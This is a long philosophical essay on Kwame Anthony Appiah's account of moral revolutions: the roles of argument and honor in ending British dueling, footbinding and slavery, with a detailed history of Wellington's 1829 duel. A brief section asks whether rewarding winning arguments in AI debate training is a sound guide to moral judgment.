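# Argument, Honor and Social Change in Moral Revolutions, and What They Imply for Supervising AI by Debate

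## Moral revolutions and the arguments that came before them

Three old practices ended during the nineteenth century and the first decades of the twentieth. British gentlemen stopped fighting duels, the formal combats with sword or pistol that settled insults. Britain abolished its trade in enslaved Africans and then slavery in its colonies. Chinese families gave up footbinding, the tight wrapping that crushed young girls' feet to keep them tiny. Critics had condemned each practice long before it ended, in the case of slavery for centuries. If people already had the arguments, what ended the practices?

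In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the practices ended when people began to find them dishonorable as well as wrong. He calls changes of this kind moral revolutions. In a small literature, philosophers now debate what the term covers and what causes such changes.

### What counts as a moral revolution

A moral revolution is a large change, within a few decades, in both what a society does and what it condemns. This definition follows Appiah, who describes a moral revolution as "a large change in a small time". For example, the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister. Less than three decades later, according to The Independent's review of *The Honour Code*, nobody could have conceived of a prime minister doing the same without legal or moral consequences. A change of opinion that didn't reduce dueling would not qualify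 as a moral revolution, and neither would a drop in dueling during a shortage of pistols if everyone still admired the men who fought.

Other philosophers define moral revolutions differently. In their 2022 survey, *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues found that the main accounts disagree about how quickly these revolutions happen. Robert Baker allows many generations to pass between someone having a revolutionary idea and the community changing its behavior, and Nigel Pleasants thinks the process is often slow and piecemeal. Klenk and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement is only apparent, since a long preparation can precede a sudden change in conduct. Dan Lowe disagrees more deeply, defining a moral revolution as a substantial majority coming to accept a general moral belief that a substantial majority had rejected. By that definition, Britain could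 have completed its revolution over dueling while gentlemen were still fighting duels.

Appiah came to the subject by two routes, one of which was an analogy with science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had shown philosophers how much they could learn about science by studying the moments when scientists abandon one framework for another. Appiah said in Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?* that thinking about the parallel with ethics "got me into this".

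The other route was a puzzle about China, which he described to the philosopher Julian Baggini in The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*. While writing an earlier book, he had read that many Chinese reformers opposed footbinding because it shamed the nation. Appiah could think of many good reasons to stop hurting three-year-old girls, and national honor was very low on the list. An invitation to lecture at Cambridge led him to look into it. He then came across dueling, which was puzzling in the same way. Law, church and ordinary morality all condemned the duel, and Enlightenment critics added that it was irrational because the outcome does not depend on who is right, yet gentlemen who understood all of this still fought.

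### A claim about argument and a claim about honor

Appiah's historical thesis has two parts that are easy to conflate. The philosopher Troy Jollimore separates them in *The Honor Code*, his review of the book for BN Review.

Appiah claims that the moral case against each practice was familiar well before the practice ended. In a passage Jollimore quotes, he writes that whatever happened, people were not "bowled over by new moral arguments". He told Baggini that defenders of the practices mostly had no answer to the arguments except that this was what they did and they could not give it up.

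Appiah argues that a change in what people found honorable was decisive. Honor, he told Big Think, is an entitlement to respect under some code. On his account, footbinding came to look like a national disgrace, dueling lost its aristocratic distinction once men of lower rank took it up, and British workers came to feel that slavery insulted all labor, including their own. Morality still plays a part because, for Appiah, an act's wrongness is what makes it shameful. Honor gives people a motive to act against a wrong they had been able to live with.

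The claim about argument concerns dates, and a historian can check it by finding the sermons, pamphlets and statutes. The claim about honor concerns causes, which are much harder to establish, and it could be false even if the claim about argument is true. For example, even if every argument against the slave trade was old by 1780, the decisive cause of abolition might have been organized protest, a change in economic interests, or the discovery that a country could manage without the trade, rather than honor.

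An argument that existed long before a moral revolution may still have helped cause it. Its age means it can't by itself explain why the revolution happened when it did, but the revolution might not have happened without it, just as a fire needs the oxygen that was already in the room. An old argument can also be new to most of the people who hear it. If the case against slavery had sat in books for a century and then reached thousands of households within a few years, it might have been a major cause of the change even though no new argument had appeared.

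So it matters how strongly one reads Appiah. Klenk and colleagues report that the philosophers they surveyed agree that "cogent, rational arguments" alone never produce a moral revolution, which still allows argument to be one cause among several. Appiah's own wording is often moderate too. He told Baggini that new arguments were not what led to change "to a significant degree", and admitted that he might be slightly overstating the role of honor because the usual view gives it none. He offers his histories, three cases that he chose himself, as making the thesis plausible.

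### Four stages between an argument and a changed practice

The claim that "the arguments were already there" could mean that someone had written the argument down, that most people had heard it, or that most people had agreed with it. These meanings differ greatly, and four stages help to distinguish them.

1. *Statement.* Someone states an argument against the practice. A society is stuck here when the argument exists but has not reached the people who keep the practice going. Many buyers of slave-grown sugar and cotton were in roughly this position. Critics had put the case against slavery into words centuries earlier, and the buyers, as Appiah describes them, did not think about how the goods were made.
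2. *Spread.* The argument becomes widely known. A society is stuck here when people have heard the argument and turn it away. Appiah imagines a planter's reply to the abolitionists: there have always been slaves, and nobody could grow cotton without them.
3. *Acceptance.* People come to agree that the practice is wrong. Britain in the last age of dueling was stuck here, at least as regards the gentlemen Appiah describes, who granted that dueling was wrong and still felt bound to fight.
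4. *Action.* People change what they do, and often their laws as well. A society can stay at this stage for years on the strength of a bad argument. The United States did so under Prohibition, its national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, a cause that Appiah counts among those that came to seem quaint or misguided.

In real societies, these stages overlap. Planters, sugar buyers and campaigners were at different stages in the same year, and a government can ban a practice before most of its subjects accept the reasons. Still, the stages show what Appiah's claim about argument would have to mean in each case. For dueling, it looks true in a strong sense, since the duelists themselves conceded the arguments against it. For slavery, it may be true only in the sense that the arguments were old and available, even if a great many people never faced them. His claim about honor then concerns what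 produced the remaining change in each society, and the amount remaining may have differed.

The stages also separate a verdict, the judgment that a practice is right or wrong, from its uptake, the process by which people come to widely accept the verdict and act on it. Appiah writes mainly about uptake. He takes it as settled that footbinding was wrong and asks, as he put it to Baggini, what "turns those recognitions of moral facts into changes in social life". He says it would be better if people stopped for the purest motives, but he would rather they stopped for the wrong reasons than not at all.

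That is a sensible view about uptake but would be a terrible way of reaching verdicts, because honor also moves men to kill daughters and sisters whom they believe to have shamed the family, a practice Appiah discusses at length and wants to end. Successful uptake doesn't prove that a verdict is correct either. Baker treats the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as a possible moral revolution, a radical change for the worse, and Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in a literature whose examples are nearly all improvements. Likewise, if an argument against footbinding persuaded nobody for three hundred years, we learn a good deal about its audience but very little about whether it was sound.

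### Three signs of future condemnation

In a 2010 *Washington Post* article, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, Appiah also tried to apply the pattern to the future. He proposed three signs that a practice is headed for condemnation. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders tend not to offer moral counterarguments and instead appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity. Third, its supporters engage in what he calls strategic ignorance, avoiding facts that would force them to see the wrong they share in. He then named four practices of his own day as candidates.

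Each sign rests on an assumption about argument. The sign that arguments are already in circulation assumes that the decisive objection to a practice usually exists well before the society gives the practice up, so it will miss a practice whose real fault nobody has yet put into words. The sign about defenders treats the quality of their arguments as evidence of whether the practice is wrong. Slaveholders had every motive to find a good moral defense of slavery, so their retreat to custom and the cotton economy suggests that none existed. This inference relies heavily on argument as a guide to right and wrong.

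Strategic ignorance is the most interesting of the three because it is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the claim that argument did not drive the change. People have no need to avoid a consideration that could not move them. Abolitionists circulated detailed pictures of slave ships and stories of the suffering below decks because they expected that people who looked would be moved. The moral principle that human beings should not be treated this way may have been old and familiar, while people had not fully taken in the fact that their sugar money paid for it. An argument needs both, and a society that knows the principle can still avoid the fact.

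It is uncertain how well the signs predict which practices will be condemned. Appiah drew them from practices that people later condemned, and a fair test would also need practices that showed the same signs and survived. He warns that not every disputed practice ends up discredited, and that it can be hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition while it is happening. By 1910 Americans had heard the arguments against drink for most of a century, and a drinker asked to defend the saloon would probably have cited custom and human nature. By those two signs, drinking looked about as likely to be condemned as slavery had. The signs may be more useful for deciding which practices to examine closely than for predicting which will be condemned.

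### Why the question now concerns AI

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because some training methods reward the system whose argument wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose choice of winner would set the reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) applied a related method to ethics. They had a language model write competing arguments about moral dilemmas and rewarded the ones that the same model, acting as judge, preferred, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. After this training, the model's verdicts stayed more consistent when the order of the options changed, but its moral judgment did not improve. Where there is no independent answer to check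 against, developers who use such a reward are taking winning as a sign of being right. Experiments have so far shown little about how safe that is on moral questions. Most tests of debate have used questions with established answers, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). The planter who heard the case against slavery and dismissed it would have been a poor judge of a debate about slavery, however good the debaters. Irving and colleagues also thought it easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, and asked whether people would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments".

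## How honor can sustain a practice or end it

Honor kept British gentlemen dueling after they had conceded that dueling was wrong, and Appiah argues that a change in honor later made them stop. He explains these seemingly conflicting effects with one mechanism, which depends on a fairly exact idea of honor.

### A right to respect

Appiah starts from the anthropologist Frank Henderson Stewart's analysis of honor as a right to respect. An honor code is the set of social rules that determine who has this right and how people lose it. The rules vary widely. In imperial China, a young man could earn respect by scoring well in the state examinations, while an emperor had it for being emperor. But Appiah thinks the underlying structure is a human universal. Someone who breaks the code loses the right to respect and, if they care about their honor, feels shame. Other people stop respecting them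 and then treat them with contempt.

An honor world is the group of people who acknowledge the same code, though the code may require different things of different members. In a 2013 Carnegie Council lecture, *Citizenship Within and Across Nations*, Appiah gave the example of eighteenth-century England, where a gentleman had to accept a challenge from another gentleman, ladies did not duel, and the proper answer to a challenge from a man of lower rank was to beat him with a horsewhip.

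Through their identities, people can also share pride or shame in what their relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens do, even when they have done nothing themselves. Appiah calls this collective honor. In *The Life of Honor*, Appiah (2012) borrows an example from J. M. Coetzee's novel *Diary of a Bad Year*, in which a South African character reads that the American government has sanctioned torture and wonders how an individual American, who now shares the shame, can save his honor.

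Someone with a sense of honor cares about deserving respect as well as getting it. Appiah contrasts such a person with Bernie Madoff, the American financier who ran an enormous fraud. Madoff was widely respected, and charities put him on their boards because he gave them money, but the money wasn't his, so he had no right to the respect. A man with a sense of honor would have been ashamed even if nobody had found out.

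Appiah also separates competitive honor from peer honor. Competitive honor comes in degrees, and people earn it by doing well against some standard, as a tennis champion does. Peer honor belongs equally to every group member in good standing, and a person either has it or doesn't. The Duke of Wellington had far more competitive honor than other aristocrats but the same peer honor, which is why he felt bound to challenge an unremarkable earl who had insulted him. Appiah bases the distinction on one that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a favorable judgment of how someone measures up. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, as drivers do when they are careful around a police officer, whether or not they think highly of the officer. Appiah uses Darwall's distinction to answer the complaint that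 honor needs a hierarchy of birth. A society can give everyone recognition respect for being human and still give some people more esteem for what they achieve.

Critics doubt that recognition and esteem can be separated this clearly. Mansfield (2011), in *Shame*, argued that recognition always includes some esteem, since nobody can recognize an officer's power without also judging whether it is legitimate. Fischer (2011), in *Honor Code*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Appiah builds too much esteem into peer honor. Gentlemen demanded deference from peasants without wanting their good opinion, and Wellington issued his challenge because the earl had failed to treat him as a gentleman, whatever the earl privately thought of him. Fischer's correction seems right, and it helps Appiah, because if peer honor is only a matter of how people treat one another, a code can force a man to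 fight even when nobody involved admires anybody.

### Why Appiah separates honor from morality

Appiah counts honor as a normative system (a set of demands about what people ought to do) separate from morality, law and religion. Morality, in his sense, concerns what we owe to other people, while honor concerns what entitles a person to respect. An honor code can grant respect for cruel acts, kind acts, or acts with no moral importance, such as winning a race. His main evidence is that dueling persisted despite every objection to it.

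He told The Philosophers' Magazine that honor is like a desire. People who have it experience its demands as reasons to act, and trying to give it to someone who lacks it is like trying to get a blind person to see color. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he also doubts that anyone could add up the claims of honor and morality and get a single answer, so a duelist who felt both might have had to choose between them.

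Dan Demetriou, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, Morris, thinks Appiah's separation of honor from morality fails. Reviewing the book for the journal *Mind*, Demetriou (2013) pointed out that if you have a right to my respect then I owe it to you, which makes honor part of morality by Appiah's own definition. The demands of honor also resemble moral ones. Duelists risked exile, their careers and God's anger to meet them, and people readily judge outsiders to be dishonorable, as if the standard applied to everyone. People have done many wicked things for honor, but that doesn't show that honor is separate from morality, since people have done wicked things in the name of justice too. Kumar and Campbell (2016), in *Honor and Moral Revolution*, take a similar position. They accept Appiah's history and argue that honor is itself a moral form of recognition respect.

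If these critics are right, a shift in honor is also a shift in moral outlook, and the contrast between moral argument and honor is smaller, though it remains. A gentleman who refuses to duel because killing is wrong has a different reason from one who refuses because dueling has become vulgar. Appiah can state his historical claim in terms of those reasons without deciding whether vulgarity is a moral failing.

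### How a code makes people do what they admit is wrong

Suppose a gentleman believes that dueling is a sin, and another gentleman insults him in public. Their peers expect him to send a challenge and will despise him if he doesn't. Nobody needs to organize this, because people who share a code automatically respond with contempt when someone breaks it. Appiah told his Carnegie Council audience that this means an honor code takes very little effort to maintain compared with laws, which need enforcement, or markets, which need payments.

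The contempt hurts because the gentleman accepts the code himself. He grew up with it, and he would think less of another man who backed down. Appiah argues that honor has its power because the standard by which other people find me wanting "is my standard, too". The gentleman also can't decide to stop minding, since people don't choose which codes matter to them or whether disrespect hurts them.

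Suppose a gentleman has been insulted, and a clergyman tells him it is wrong to kill a man over it. He already agrees, but he is worried about losing the respect of the people he lives with, and the sermon doesn't address that. He can accept all of it and still challenge the other man to a duel in the morning. Refusing would also do little for anyone else, because the other gentlemen would face the same expectations the next day. A code of honor can therefore survive in a group where many members privately want it gone.

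### What can change a code

The pressure on the gentleman depends on who else follows the code, whose opinion he cares about, and whether people take the practice seriously. Appiah's histories include an example of each of these changing.

Membership matters when a practice marks off a class, as dueling did, on Appiah's account, until shop assistants took it up.

The audience whose respect a group wants can also change. People easily ignore contempt from those whose judgment they don't value. In an email reported in Chapter 16's *Rehabilitating Honor*, Appiah says that many Pakistanis take little notice of American criticism because the critics show no background respect for them, and that many Americans don't care what Pakistanis think for much the same reason. When a group does come to value a new audience's opinion, its members start to judge their own customs by that audience's standards,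 as Chinese reformers such as Kang Youwei did with footbinding. Appiah sees the same process in the United States during the Cold War, when racism was damaging the country's reputation in its contest with the Soviet Union. He thinks concern for national honor helped to end some of the worst of that racism.

Ridicule may do more damage to an honor code than moral condemnation does. People can admire someone they think is doing wrong, and dueling had some glamour for a long time even though it was considered a sin. They find it much harder to admire someone they are laughing at. Since honor is a concern to be worthy of respect, people lose that reason to follow a practice when it makes them look ridiculous.

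Honor can then begin to work against the practice. If the people whose respect counts hold a moral standard, those who break it lose respect, and in Appiah's phrase "morality gains social traction". Chinese critics had called footbinding cruel for centuries. A reformer who agreed with them, and who now also cared how his country looked abroad, had a further motive to act, because he was ashamed to belong to a nation that did this. Collective honor gave this motive even to people who had never bound a child's feet. The old moral arguments were "not irrelevant", Appiah says, because honor needs a standard and here the standard was a moral one.

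This fits footbinding better than it fits the other cases. When gentlemen came to see dueling as vulgar or absurd, their shame did not come from the wrongness of killing. Appiah says in the same lecture that British workers who resented slavery as an insult to labor were defending their own honor rather than the dignity of the slave. In his histories, honor sometimes stops protecting a practice, for reasons that may have nothing to do with morality, and sometimes people lose honor because the practice is wrong. Only the second gives morality traction in his sense.

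### How the same steps can entrench a bad practice

These steps can help bad causes as well as good ones. In 1929 the Church of Scotland, which ran missions and schools among the Kikuyu people of colonial Kenya, began campaigning against their custom of female genital cutting. Appiah described the result in his Carnegie Council lecture. Large numbers of Kikuyu left the church and founded independent ones. The leading anticolonial organization, under the future president Jomo Kenyatta, attacked the church's policy, and the custom became a nationalist cause. By the time of the Mau Mau rebellion, it was part of what it meant to be Kikuyu.

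In both China and Kenya, foreigners condemned a painful custom that families imposed on girls, and national honor was at stake. But many Kikuyu heard the criticism as one more insult from their rulers, so keeping the custom became the honorable response. Appiah thinks the custom would probably have died out quietly if the church had left it alone. He offers no evidence for that, but the backlash still shows that an appeal to collective honor can sustain a custom as well as end it.

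He explains the difference by saying that the successful critics in China took the trouble to understand its civilization and showed respect for it. That is plausible, and useful advice for campaigners, but the distinction is easy to draw once the outcome is known. To test it, someone would have to judge how respectful a range of campaigns were before learning which had worked.

Honor killing, the murder of daughters and sisters in the family's name, is Appiah's fourth case, and it is unfinished. A woman may be killed for having sex outside marriage, or because a man has raped her. Appiah quotes a United Nations report from 2000, which estimated that perhaps as many as 5,000 women and girls died this way each year. He doubts that repeating the moral case will help, since people already know that Islam forbids the killings. He wants reformers to turn honor against them, and in *Unshackling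 a great notion* (Reisz, 2010) he points to a Pakistani human rights lawyer who asked what kind of honor there is in killing an unarmed woman. Appiah told The Philosophers' Magazine that the approach seemed to be working in some places, where young men had held up posters with the message that honor means protecting one's sister. The posters are weak evidence, because they show only what young men were willing to say in public, and only a fall in the number of killings would show that the approach works. Mansfield also raises a worry about the consequences of success, noting that feminists have preferred to rely on the police out of a reasonable fear that men who act as women's protectors will want something in return.

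### The argument, premise by premise

Appiah doesn't set out his case as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The moral case against dueling, footbinding and slavery was familiar long before each practice ended.
2. People carried on regardless, so knowing the moral case was not enough to make them stop.
3. Respect and contempt move nearly everyone, whether they like it or not.
4. Each practice ended as it stopped bringing honor or began to bring shame.
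5. Therefore changes in honor codes ended the practices, and reformers who want to end others should work through honor.

If most of the people involved knew the moral case, the history shows that the case was not enough. That condition is doubtful for slavery, because many buyers of sugar had never faced the argument. Even where most people did know the case, the history doesn't show that honor was what was missing.

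Appiah relies on David Hume, John Locke and common experience for the claim that respect moves nearly everyone. He excepts only sociopaths and perhaps an occasional saint. Few people would dispute this, but a motive that is always present can't explain why a practice ended in one decade rather than another, so his argument depends heavily on the claim that honor shifted at the right time.

That claim comes close to being true by definition. A moral revolution includes a change in what a society condemns, and people seldom respect what they condemn, so any moral revolution will bring a loss of honor for the old practice. To count as a cause, the loss of honor has to begin before most people change their conduct, and it has to come from something other than a growing belief that the practice is wrong. Appiah does offer such sources, namely mockery by foreigners, the duel's spread down the social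 scale, and workers' pride in their labor. They are the strongest part of his argument because historians can look for evidence of them.

But other things were changing at the same time, including some that Appiah himself describes. In explaining the end of dueling, he also mentions the rise of businessmen and officials who liked orderly procedures, and the spread of an Evangelical movement that thought the duel ungodly. He told a Carnegie Council audience that the campaign against footbinding depended on both respectful dialogue and the creation of societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Even if everyone was ashamed of the custom, a family that stopped on its own risked leaving its daughter unmarried, and the pledges removed that risk.

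Appiah's conclusion that changes within honor codes "brought these evils to an end" goes further than his evidence allows. The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that honor was one of several causes and that in some cases the practice might have lasted much longer without it. That would still give reformers a reason to pay attention to honor, but no reason to expect it to be enough.

### Honor or mere reputation?

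Sharon Krause, a political theorist who has written her own defense of honor, thinks Appiah's cases mostly illustrate a desire for recognition rather than honor. In *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, Krause (2011) treats honor as a mixed motive. People of honor want recognition from others, but they also want to live up to a principled code, and their self-respect always matters to them as much as other people's respect does. She finds very little about principle in Appiah's histories. Her main example is Kang, who warned the Chinese emperor that nothing exposed the country to ridicule so much as footbinding, which she says is a worry about China's reputation.

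Someone who cares only about reputation can protect it by hiding the practice, whereas someone who wants to deserve respect has to give up the practice. In one of Appiah's examples, Captain Ian Fishback reported American soldiers' abuse of prisoners in Iraq partly because he thought the abuse dishonored the army, while others wanted to keep such things quiet to protect the army's name. When Baggini pressed him on this conflict in The Philosophers' Magazine, Appiah agreed that honor has a "structural problem". People want respect as well as the right to it, and sometimes the wish for respect is stronger.

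Appiah has a good answer about Kang himself, although he doesn't address it to Krause. Kang thought, as his Western critics did, that binding girls' feet was pointlessly cruel. His sisters' pain had distressed him, and he refused to have his daughters' feet bound, although this dismayed his family and in-laws. He was ashamed because footbinding violated a standard he held himself, which is honor in Krause's full sense.

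If Kang's own conscience was enough to make him spare his daughters, he appealed to national shame to persuade other people. The appeal shows what he expected to move the emperor, but not whether the thousands who joined the anti-footbinding societies cared about cruelty, China's reputation, or their children's marriages.

Losing this dispute would matter little to Appiah, because his purpose is practical and he accepts wrong reasons if they get people to stop. That is reasonable as long as people do stop. But a group that cares only about its reputation could carry on in secret, so a reformer who relied on reputation would need a way to check.

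### Religion, and reasoning about honor

Demetriou asks why honor should have the leading role. He suggests that moral progress plausibly comes from a better understanding of moral reasons, and that institutions built on other kinds of reasons, such as honor and religion, will tend to hold it back. He says someone could write a parallel book arguing that moral revolutions have to wait until religious feeling supports them, with chapters on free speech, gay marriage and the separation of church and state. The three histories might even supply some of the material, since the reviewer for New Humanist thought religious arguments were central to both sides in all of them.

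Appiah could reply that churches had condemned dueling for centuries while Christian gentlemen went on fighting. But a church's condemnation differs from a change in what ordinary believers feel, and the Evangelical movement, which he lists among the causes of the duel's decline, looks like such a change. Appiah conceded to Baggini that he might be slightly overstating the role of honor to correct a view that gave it none. This is a fair defense of the book's emphasis, but it gives up any claim that honor is uniquely important and leaves the more modest point that philosophers had been wrong to ignore it.

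Demetriou's other, more fundamental objection is that Appiah confuses two meanings of "honor." Honor can mean prestige, which a society can attach to almost anything, including tiny feet or light skin. It can also mean a set of principles about when prestige is deserved, for example that opponents should be equals and fight fairly, or that esteem should depend on performance, not race or sex. People can understand such principles better or worse and argue about them.

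The Pakistani lawyer did this. Appiah told Reisz that she took one feature of the existing code, that honorable men protect women, noticed that it was in tension with killing them, and suggested where a more consistent code would lead. This is reasoning, even though it starts from honor. Kumar and Campbell similarly claim that working-class Britons already believed slavery was wrong, and that pressure to be morally consistent then led them to protest against American slavery as an affront to their own honor. If so, argument did more to change conduct than Appiah's contrast suggests. His claim would still hold in a narrower form: people didn't need new arguments that the practices harmed their victims, though they may have needed new arguments about what honor required.

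Arguments of this kind have a weakness, because a man who takes the lawyer's question seriously can make his code consistent in two ways. He can conclude that killing his sister would be dishonorable, or that a woman who has shamed her family is no longer one of the women he has to protect, which is roughly what the men who kill already believe. To reject the second conclusion, he needs the ordinary moral judgment that his sister has done nothing to deserve death.

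## The end of dueling in Britain

Many British gentlemen fought duels while accepting the case against them, and the best-documented British duel shows how that could happen.

### Battersea Fields, 1829

Early in 1829, Wellington's government was taking a bill through Parliament to allow Catholics to sit there. The Earl of Winchilsea, a fervent Protestant in Wellington's own Tory party, attacked him in a letter that the *Standard* newspaper printed on 16 March. Wellington had helped to found King's College London as an Anglican institution the year before, and Winchilsea claimed he did this to hide his plans for the Catholics. Winchilsea had also been abusing the prime minister in the House of Lords, but parliamentary immunity covered what he said there. Outside Parliament, gentlemen treated a public attack on a man's motives as an insult he had to answer.

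Dolphin's *Gentlemanly Satisfaction* reconstructs what followed from the papers of Sir Henry Hardinge, the minister who acted as Wellington's second (the friend who negotiated for a duelist and went to the field with him). Wellington asked for an apology. Winchilsea offered to express regret if Wellington would state that he had not been planning the Catholic bill when he backed the college. Wellington replied that nobody had the right to make him answer charges another man had dreamed up, and on the evening of 20 March he sent a challenge.

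They met at about eight the next morning in Battersea Fields, south of the Thames. The seconds stood them twelve paces apart. Appiah also says Wellington complained that his opponent was too near a ditch and would fall in if hit. Wellington fired and missed. Winchilsea, who had kept his pistol at his side, fired into the air, and his second then produced a written statement of regret. Wellington said it was not an apology. The second pencilled in the words "in apology", and the duke touched his hat and rode away.

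Winchilsea had planned this. In a sealed letter written the night before, he admitted that he had been wrong to publish his accusation and said he would not shoot at the duke. But he thought that if he withdrew it before the duel, people might say things that would make his life "utterly worthless". An apology before the shots might have looked like fear, and his second explained afterwards that a man so much in the wrong couldn't honorably apologize until he had stood his opponent's fire.

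So the duel tested whether Winchilsea was brave, not whether his accusation was true. Dolphin finds that it was false, because Wellington opened the college's inaugural meeting in June 1828 and changed his mind about the Catholics about five weeks later, at the end of July.

Appiah thinks Wellington fought because his honor as a gentleman required it. In a letter a month later, Wellington described a more calculated decision. He called the duel "as much part of the Roman Catholic question" as anything else he had done to pass the bill, and said he had seen at once the advantage Winchilsea's letter gave him. The courts would not sit until May, and he needed the bill by mid-April. His staff sent seventeen of the documents to a friendly newspaper on the day of the duel. He was pleased with the result, and reported that men were now ashamed to repeat the slanders against him.

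This makes it less plausible that the honor code left Wellington no choice, but the code still mattered. He could use a duel to shame his critics only because the peers whose votes he needed still respected a man who fought.

### Arguments that had been around for centuries

By 1829 the case against dueling was old, and it had come from churchmen, lawyers and philosophers:

- **1563.** The Council of Trent, the assembly that reformed the Catholic Church, excommunicated duelists and their seconds.
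- **1614.** Francis Bacon, then attorney general, published his speech against duels. He argued that they took punishment out of the law's hands and rested on a false idea of honor.
- **1720.** John Cockburn, a clergyman, published a long history of duels to show how wicked they were and why the state should suppress them.
- **1785.** William Paley, whose textbook of moral philosophy was widely read, argued that a duel is absurd as a punishment, because the injured man is as likely to be shot as the offender. He could not see how it repaired an injury either.
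- **1797.** William Wilberforce, the campaigner against the slave trade, condemned the duelist for preferring the good opinion of men to that of God.

Some Enlightenment critics argued from honor, saying that it took more courage to refuse a challenge than to accept one. This argument failed along with the others, which suggests that reformers need to do more than put their case in the language of honor.

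Paley said that men gave and accepted challenges only to avoid looking like cowards. He saw that his own argument, that a duel was useless as a punishment, would therefore not dissuade them. The law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, but juries were reluctant to convict a gentleman who had fought fairly. In 1822 James Stuart killed Sir Alexander Boswell, who had been trying to fire into the air, and a court in Edinburgh acquitted Stuart. Officers who complained through official channels instead of fighting could be shunned. *Killing with Courtesy* (Banks, 2008) describes a Captain Bulkley, who in 1785 asked for an official inquiry into another officer's offensive behavior. His fellow officers refused to speak to him until he had fought the man.

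### Appiah's explanation

Appiah thinks the gentlemen's honor world lost its isolation in the early nineteenth century. With cheap newspapers and wider literacy, working people read about aristocrats' quarrels and judged them. The Catholic Relief Act of 1829 and the Reform Act of 1832 weakened the old ruling class politically.

Meanwhile merchants, lawyers, doctors and other self-made men had begun to fight duels to show that they too were gentlemen, so a duel no longer proved that a man was an aristocrat. Appiah borrows Oscar Wilde's thought, quoted in The Independent, that war will fascinate people as long as they think it wicked and lose its popularity once they think it vulgar. Appiah argues that dueling also lost its appeal once it seemed vulgar. People began to laugh at it, and he concludes that "ridicule at last did more than morality to kill dueling".

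There is good evidence that the audience for duels had changed. Andrew, a historian of the opposition to dueling, found that eighteenth-century newspapers often reported duels in a few lines without naming the men, and at least one treated private honor as no business of the public. In 1829 Londoners could read the letters of the prime minister, Wellington, on the afternoon of his duel, and people of all ranks had opinions about it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham addressed him as "ILL-ADVISED MAN" and asked him to consider the confusion his death would have caused. Sir Walter Scott's son-in-law thought that a man who had beaten Napoleon had no need "to go to war with a Booby", though he admired how Wellington had carried it off. Corfield reports in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* that other critics asked why ordinary people should obey the law when such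 eminent men broke it. But George IV approved of the duel and nobody forced Wellington from office, so mockery had not yet made dueling disreputable at the top of society.

### How often men fought, and how often they died

King's College London counts just over 172 recorded duels in the reign of George III (1760–1820), with 69 deaths and 96 serious wounds. About one in five of the men who fought in them was killed. That rate is probably much too high for the typical duel, because nobody kept a register of duels and a fatal one was more newsworthy than one in which both men missed.

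Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, examined accounts of duels in and around London from 1660 to 1800. More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, and another quarter were wounded. When pistols replaced swords in the later eighteenth century, the risk of death fell by roughly two-thirds. He points out that these figures exaggerate the danger, because bloodless duels were less likely to be recorded.

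The sword had favored the better fencer, while anyone could quickly learn to fire a pistol, so the change also made it easier for men without a gentleman's training to fight. Seconds, who had once joined in the fighting, became negotiators. The aim shifted from beating an opponent to showing courage, as it had for Winchilsea. Shoemaker attributes all this to a growing dislike of violence, new ideas of polite behavior, and a sense that a man's honor lay within him. He rejects the explanation that the duel changed because the middle classes took it up.

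If he is right, ideas about honor and violence had been changing for a century before Wellington's duel. For most of that time, these changes made dueling safer but did not end it, and safer duels may have been easier to justify.

Dueling in Britain ended fairly abruptly. In a 1988 study, Antony Simpson counted duels fought by Britons and found a peak, then a gradual decline, then a sharp drop. Figures for Kent, which Banks cites from the historian J. S. Cockburn, suggest that the drop came around 1840. Shootings made up 26 percent of the county's homicides in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 17 percent in the 1830s, but only 2 percent in the 1840s. Not every shooting was a duel, and one county's homicides are a small sample, but the figures show no sign that men stopped shooting each other in the decade after Wellington's duel.

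### Did the wrong sort of people take it up?

Victorian newspapers claimed that the aristocracy had abandoned dueling to "ridicule and shopboys", and the work of Simpson and other historians supports a version of this. Banks rejects it, and his counts give him some support. He found five duels involving lawyers between 1790 and 1794 but firm evidence of only seven between 1800 and 1840. In the Manchester newspapers he sampled, the nearest duel to the city took place in Liverpool in 1805, between two militia officers. If self-made men were lowering the duel's prestige by copying it, one would expect to find more of them dueling, especially in Manchester.

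Donna Andrew proposed in 1980 that the commercial middle class helped to end dueling by condemning it. In a passage quoted by Banks, she says this class replaced the aristocracy's idea of a gentleman with its own. Appiah argues instead that the newcomers damaged the duel by taking it up themselves. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they imply different things about argument. On Andrew's account, people who had long disapproved of dueling gained the power to make their disapproval count.

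Appiah discounts the moral arguments as a cause partly because they were so old, but ridicule of dueling was not new either. *The Times* reported in 1786 that two tailors had met in Hyde Park to fight over a woman, and it ran exactly the same story in 1791. Appiah could fairly reply that those jokes mocked tailors for imitating gentlemen and so left the gentleman's duel its dignity, whereas the cartoonists of 1829 were laughing at a duke.

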